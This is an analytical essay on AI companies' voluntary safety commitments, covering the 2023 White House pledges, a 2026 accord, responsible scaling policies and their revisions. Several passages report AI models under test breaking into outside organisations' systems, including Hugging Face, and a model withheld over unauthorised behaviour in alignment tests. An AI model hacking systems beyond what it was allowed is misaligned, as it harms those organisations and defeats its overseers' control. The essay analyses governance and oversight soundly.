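Wang and three colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, examined whether the companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's exact wording. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, giving a point if the company had published enough by 31 December 2024 to show that it met that part of the pledge.

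The researchers gathered each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and similar documents by hand. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more material on each of the 480 questions. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish. Two researchers scored every question separately, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

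OpenAI came first. Its score works out as follows:

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | |
| Model weight security | 3 | 2 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 2 | |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 4 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | Reports on limitations and on appropriate uses |
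| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | Empowering its trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 30 | 25 | |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30 points, or 83.3%. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts more than twice as much as model weight security, which has three. This makes little difference to OpenAI's score, which would have been 85% if the eight commitments had counted equally.

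Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The published abstract gives an average of 52%. Other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%, but the printed scores for the 16 companies average 52.5%.

The four highest scorers are the companies whose chief executives attended the May 2023 meeting. They also founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, the month of the first pledges. Wang and colleagues found that the July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. They also found that Forum members averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. The two comparisons are nearly the same because, by the end of 2024, the Forum's members were all the July signatories except Inflection.

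The researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the pledges better. That would be unsurprising, because the White House settled the text with companies that already did much of what was in it, then offered it to others with different businesses.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. This is one of the more serious pledges, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. Some of the zeros may be harmless, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and several of the September signatories mostly do not build their own models.

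Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Eight companies scored nothing for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, although such rewards work only if people know about them. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. All 16 earned a point for reporting what their models can do, which companies already advertise.

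### What the scores measure

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security gets the same score as one with no security. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a signatory could fulfill most of the others privately and still score badly.

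The scoring was also generous at times. The researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eight companies earned full marks for watermarking although they made no audio or image models. Excluding those eight from the watermarking questions lowers the companies' share of the available points from 52.5% to about 49%.

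Many judgements were close. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 questions (76%), while random answers would have matched on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, and a phrase like "advancing privacy" does seem hard to score consistently.

We also can't tell from the scores what the companies would have done without the pledges. To find out, someone would have to apply the same 30 indicators to the companies' conduct before July 2023, or to similar developers that never signed, such as xAI.

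An earlier check had similar results. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, there was evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Both checks relied on what the companies chose to disclose.

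The pledges outlasted Biden's presidency. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which had built on them, but nobody undid the pledges. They were easy to leave in place because they needed no office or budget. It remains unknown whether companies kept them when doing so was expensive, and none of the 30 indicators tests this.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Three years after the first pledges, some of the same executives asked for binding rules. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into outside organisations' systems. Some of the targets never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Then in mid-September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and posted his concerns on X, and dire warnings about AI spread across social media.

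Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with an essay arguing that companies should develop new models more slowly until safeguards could catch up. He wrote that the best way to achieve this was to regulate every frontier AI company in the United States. He wanted rules on transparency, third-party audits, and outside evaluators permanently based inside the companies. Nautilus reports in *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to having such evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right."

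Executives have both public-spirited and selfish reasons to ask for a rule like this. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, so an executive who sincerely wants to slow down has good reason to want a law. An executive may also want the law because it would hold back competitors. Altman's commitment to embedded evaluators is the easiest of these statements to test, because OpenAI could carry it out without waiting for Congress or a rival.

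The administration was divided. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, an article in the Hindustan Times, reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met other officials almost daily to consider safeguards. Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system. David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were among those urging Trump to keep regulation light. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk also raised concerns with Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and the plan stalled.

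Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but also helped block a regulator. He may have objected only to that particular plan, but his actions fit the pattern AI Now saw in OpenAI's earlier lobbying, in which support for regulation weakened once a specific proposal appeared.

Trump rejected the calls, saying the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned a technology podcast's live event. Huang took the call on stage, and Trump told the audience that AI would not take over.

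### Zuckerberg's draft

The successor to the 2023 pledges began at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to their conversation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the industry could take to its next meeting with Trump.

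Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes what followed. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang gathered support for it among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Trump and six executives signed it that day as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The title reflects an order of the same date telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

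The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. All these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 pledges. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the original seven, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch.

The accord fills one page and sets out four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

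1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives the reports.

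The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

The agreement included only one of the measures Amodei had called for two weeks earlier, the external audit, and made it voluntary. It left out the slowdown, the legal duty and the permanent evaluators. The warning about models that hack into other systems looks like a response to the summer's incidents, but the drafting history suggests that the rest of the text came from bargaining. The first version was written by a chief executive who had just helped to stall a regulator, and the agreement was signed by another who had asked for regulation. It gave Trump something to announce without requiring the administration to regulate anyone.

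### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start, and something "the whole industry could come to". Trump went further, calling it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* in the Hindustan Times.

The most detailed defence came from *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato liked the accord's flexibility, because companies can change their methods as the technology changes and choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, audit records could help a court decide whether a company was reckless or unlucky. Cato also thought that federal regulators might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise. But it complained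 that the accord leaves unclear when the government may intervene, and questioned how long self-regulation could last.

Other critics focused on how much the accord lets companies decide for themselves. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that it was "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them. Tom Wheeler made a similar complaint for Brookings in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026). Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, paraphrased the signatories' message as a request to trust them and leave them unregulated.

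Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former employee of CFIUS, raised another objection, to the accord's wording. CFIUS is the government committee that negotiates security conditions with companies when foreigners invest in them. By law those conditions must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the accord, the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only for their regular meetings.

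The words "believe" and "should" do weaken the 2026 text, but near the end the companies also state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is about as firm as the 2023 pledges. The bigger problem is that it is unclear what "this" requires. A company could keep its word by setting up weak controls and hiring an auditor to confirm that they were operating as intended.

### The December deadlines

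Critics had also noticed that the accord contained no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
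| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

The dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask a company who its auditor is. The order is odd, though, because the companies may hire their auditors a month before settling the standards those auditors will check. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The last item is only an aim, as the White House's wording shows in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

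The accord contains no penalty for an AI company that misses a deadline, though the company may face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The European Central Bank, by contrast, has legal powers over the banks it supervises, and a bank that ignores it can expect consequences. PYMNTS reports that it had given the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks.

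### The two agreements compared

| | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 companies |
| Content | Three pages, with eight commitments | One page, with four layers of control |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous systems, bias, privacy and other harms to society | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that break into other systems |
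| Deadlines | None | None at first, then five for December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Outside checks | Outsiders attack the models before release | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | No duty to publish audit results |
| Enforcement | No penalties | No penalties |

Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify compliance. These recommendations are a useful standard for judging the accord.

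The accord is more precise than the 2023 pledges about who inside a company is responsible for safety, but less precise about what a safe model is or which tests to run. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass their audits after meeting very different standards.

The 2026 accord suits its signatories better because all six train AI models, while the 2023 list included several companies that mostly used models made by others. The group is also narrower, without two of the largest technology companies in the world. The accord's four layers leave out watermarks, bias, privacy and the protection of model weights, all of which the 2023 pledges covered. Of those pledges, the companies had disclosed least about the one to protect model weights.

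The accord is a step back for public verification. In 2023 companies promised to publish reports on their models, which is partly why researchers could later score the companies. In 2026 they promised audits, which could reveal much more than a company's own report, but they have to share the findings only with their boards. If the companies publish nothing voluntarily, researchers repeating Wang's study could record that the companies had hired auditors, but little about what the auditors found.

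Neither agreement requires a company to hold back a model that fails testing, although the first two of the eight pledges of 2023, on red-teaming and information sharing, came under a heading about making products safe before release. The accord requires companies to fix problems, but not to delay release until they have done so. In the week the companies signed it, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. None of OpenAI's promises to either president required this expensive decision.

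## Company safety frameworks and the promise to pause

By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it and its main rivals had written safety frameworks with rules about when to hold a model back. The earliest frameworks included a promise to pause, which went further than anything the companies had promised a president.

### Who invented the if-then policy

In early 2023 a small team called ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves to new computers and gather money and resources without human help, and found that they could not. The team belonged to Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and later became an independent organisation, METR. Its work raised the question of what a company should do when a model eventually passed such a test. A company that waited until then to decide would be deciding with a finished product ready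 and rivals close behind.

ARC Evals proposed that companies write down in advance which capabilities they could not yet handle safely, test for them regularly, and promise to go no further until they had the right protections. The team called this a responsible scaling policy. Holden Karnofsky, who had stepped back from running Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety directly, helped develop the idea. He later called it an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards.

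Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Experts outside the company had therefore developed the idea before any company adopted it, which suggests that they persuaded Anthropic to do so. However, they were not complete outsiders, since Christiano and Karnofsky both had close ties to Anthropic's leaders.

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones, and Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that safeguards would become a condition of launching its own models and that rivals would adopt similar policies. The promise to pause depended heavily on two other hopes it listed. Anthropic expected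 that a model reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company.

### From threshold to pause

The rule on chemical and biological weapons shows how the policy worked. This is the 2025 version, under which Anthropic first had to raise its safeguards:

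1. **Threshold.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon.
2. **Timing.** Anthropic tests a model fully once it has four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested, or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation, so a model trained with twice the operations, by a method twice as efficient, has 2 × 2 = 4 times as much.
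3. **Test.** Testers try to draw out the model's best performance on relevant tasks. Anthropic then has to make the case that the model is well short of the threshold, so doubt counts in favour of stronger safeguards.
4. **Safeguards.** If Anthropic can't make that case, ASL-3 applies. Automatic filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and tighter security protects the model's weights from thieves.
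5. **Pause.** If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires prompt action to bring the interim risk down to an acceptable level. If Anthropic cannot do even that, it withdraws the model, and it does not train anything as capable until its security has caught up.

A pause was the last resort in a long procedure, and Anthropic's own staff made the judgement at every step. They decided how hard to test, whether the case was convincing and what interim risk was acceptable.

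### A route to a pause, or a substitute for one

Within weeks, people who worried about AI were arguing over whether the new policy helped. That March, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter calling for a pause without explaining what would end it. Supporters of if-then policies thought it was better to specify what evidence would start a pause and what safeguards would end it. They also thought people who disagreed about how near the danger was could still agree on these conditions.

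The inventors of company safety policies did not claim that the policies were enough. Christiano wrote in October 2023 that a lasting, global and enforced pause would reduce the risk more than even very good company policies, but would be costly and politically difficult. He backed the policies because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations if he thought they made it less likely. Karnofsky wrote that month that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, and described the policies as a compromise with people who saw things differently.

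Critics expected the compromise to displace the pause. Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how companies manage risk, pointed out that ordinary risk management starts by stating how likely and how severe a harm can be before it is intolerable. Anthropic's policy contained no such figure, so outsiders had no standard for judging whether a risk was "acceptable". He also disliked the name, because "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling will continue. Other sceptics worried that a developer could train a model three times the size of its last one without having to test it.

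Much of this disagreement was about whether legislators would treat a voluntary promise as a draft law or as a reason not to pass one. Christiano has been closer to right so far, since the European Union, California and New York all now require large developers to write safety frameworks. But none of those rules sets a capability level at which every developer must pause.

### How the frameworks spread

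OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published their own frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. This record gives Anthropic a good claim to be an institutional entrepreneur. The claim is stronger for OpenAI and Google DeepMind than for the other companies, because most of the others published after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks.

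Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic puts pressure on rivals. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, although he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. If the safety frameworks did, rivals adopted them more to stop losing recruits than because they were persuaded of the frameworks' merits.

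### The exit clauses

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which it later widened. Williams and Freund quote both versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. From October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the American government.

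Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic could use an ordinary careless competitor as an excuse to continue instead of pausing, which the 2023 wording had not allowed. A race between several companies is likely to include such a competitor.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the other revisions:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with the pause promise and the emergency exception |
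| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception; full tests at least every six months instead of every three; fewer tests and safeguards fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the pause promise |
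| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

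Some of these changes tightened the policy, most clearly version 3.2. Two of the earlier ones came at suspicious moments. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In the same update it doubled the time allowed between tests, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic volunteered information that nobody outside the company could have found, so the episode counts mildly in favour of its conduct in practice.

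The May 2025 edit is harder to excuse. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that standard. It reasoned that weapons risk comes mainly from many people getting access to unguarded models, which is more likely to result from a trick for evading the filters than from theft by one of a few employees. That may well be right, but Anthropic should have made the argument earlier.

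### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0, which removed the if-then commitment's strongest clause, took effect on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the if-then commitment and by then worked at Anthropic, led the work on the new version. Anthropic gave three reasons for removing the clause.

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue easily that the risk was low. Passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory trials had finished, more powerful models were available. Evidence this murky was no use for persuading other companies or governments.
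- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND ranks security for model weights on a five-step scale. RAND considers the top level, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

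A worry about competition was behind all three. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument from ambiguity is weaker than it looks. Under Anthropic's old policy, doubt was a reason for stronger safeguards, and the company had applied ASL-3 on that basis. Unclear evidence makes it hard to persuade others to stop, but a company can still stop on its own. The argument from impossible safeguards is sound for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. But version 3.0 also turned SL4 from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry, and RAND's verdict on SL5 doesn't show that SL4 was unachievable.

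Williams and Freund report another reason, which seems to me the most persuasive and is the least flattering. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that it had crossed one. The dates fit this explanation. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of its thresholds. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had at least begun to publish the kind of risk analysis that crossing the lower threshold would have required.

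### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every developer should do. Its own commitments are modest and include keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. It also added two kinds of document.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that explains how dangerous it thinks its models are, what protects against the dangers, and why it decided to go ahead. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with dates, which Anthropic describes as public goals it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. It has met some of them, including one to build a system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap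 Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later accepted it with reservations. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that admitting this was better than maintaining a promise it would not honour. They also valued the risk reports, since no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a report admitting high risk, published alongside a launch, would not. Anthropic would also still be setting its own goals and judging whether it had met them.

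Some people also complained that Anthropic had broken its word. Many had understood the promise to be binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Anthropic does not appear to have broken the promise while it was in force. It expected the promise to become too burdensome and withdrew it before having to choose between pausing and going ahead without the required safeguards. The distinction matters, but it would be little comfort to someone who had joined the company or opposed a law because of the promise. On the four tests of durability, the promise failed when its text was withdrawn, before the test of cost could begin.

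### When Anthropic would still stop

Some of the promise survives in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development or release in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
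- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own safety measures are as good as theirs.

This does not cover the situation the industry has been in, where several companies are close together and some are much less careful than others. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

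The threshold for automated research is difficult to apply. The main way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Over two normal years it would grow 81-fold, so progress has doubled if that growth happens in one year. The threshold also requires that AI, rather than more staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup.

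In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had reached this threshold. It disclosed this in a filing to investors, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), and made no separate announcement. Anthropic based the finding on its forecasts for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had appeared five days earlier. METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant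 researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

Nobody had to pause as a result. The policy instead calls for comprehensive records of AI development inside the company, ambitious security research, systematic checks of the models' behaviour, and outside review of the risk reports. At a similar level of acceleration, the 2025 version had required something much harder, security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. The current version only recommends this to the industry, so the rewrite had practical consequences within nine months.

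It also gives some support to the argument about incentives. Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work, and it based the announcement on forecasts, without waiting for proof.

### Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other companies' promises changed in a similar direction:

| Company | Original promise | Later text |
|---|---|---|
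| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place; stop developing it if the risk is still "critical" | April 2025: have safeguards before releasing a model with "high" capability, and during development for "critical" capability; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if a model nears a critical level before safeguards are ready, put release or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests | February 2025: the safeguards are recommendations for the industry as a whole, and Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same |
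| Meta | February 2025: do not release a "high" risk model; stop developing a "critical" risk one | By June 2026: a fuller framework, with provisions on losing control of AI |

OpenAI's exit clause has the most conditions. Before relaxing a requirement, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly disclose what it was doing, and check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the rival in question. The 2025 text kept a promise to halt development of a "critical" model until OpenAI had determined what safeguards it would need. Google DeepMind's exit clause has no comparable conditions, but its original promise was already loose because it always allowed "other steps" instead of a pause.

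A model reached Meta's thresholds only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Meta's promise to stop would therefore not apply if people could do the same harm with someone else's model.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat in 2026 as an excuse for their own. The dates suggest that companies had begun retreating much earlier. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on what other companies did in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. We can't tell from the sequence whether they copied one another, as they had with the frameworks themselves, or responded separately to the same competition.

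### The Summer 2026 index

The best-known attempt to grade companies on safety is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used material published by 3 June and a survey that five of the companies completed. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators and gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

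| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause, and accused them of changing the standards they had set. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The panel also wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety group, and could not tell who at Google DeepMind, other than its executives, could halt a release.

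The institute campaigns as well as grading companies, and it organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its fears about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies like itself that let customers download and adapt their models. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

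The finding about pauses still holds, and anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. The letter grades are less reliable. Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework, a B-, only months after dropping the promise the reviewers most wanted it to restore. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework but still avoided an F, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation.

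### OpenAI's computing pledge

Companies also made safety promises to themselves outside the frameworks. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over the next four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to the computing power the company had promised it, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products".

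OpenAI's promise to give safety research 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 sounded easy to check, but the company never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the end. Even on the most generous reading, the pledge would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's fast-growing total. The promise failed in less than a year, at a time when OpenAI could not use any chip assigned to safety research for its products.

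### Restraint that cost something

Companies have also held models back at real expense. The written frameworks explain only part of this.

The best evidence for the frameworks is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out, which was enough to require ASL-3 under its policy. Anthropic says it developed its filters to comply, which is believable because the rule was dated and defined the safeguards. However, Anthropic itself describes the costs as reasonable, and it sold the model with the filters running. The rule changed how Anthropic released the model but did not require it to withhold the model.

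Anthropic gave up more by limiting the release of Mythos. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything as capable. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that its scaling policy had not required the limited release. Version 3.0 of the policy contained no threshold for cyberattacks and had removed the earlier version's reference to watching for them.

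In 2026, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The pause was prompted by this incident, not by a test result. On 28 September that year, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and the need to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

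The summer's break-ins are a more likely cause of those standards than the Preparedness Framework, since another break-in would have been very damaging. The framework may have contributed, because it had given OpenAI staff and procedures for testing models before release. But the thresholds in its 2025 text covered models' capabilities in biology, cyberattacks and AI research, whereas the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

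Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He still considers a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

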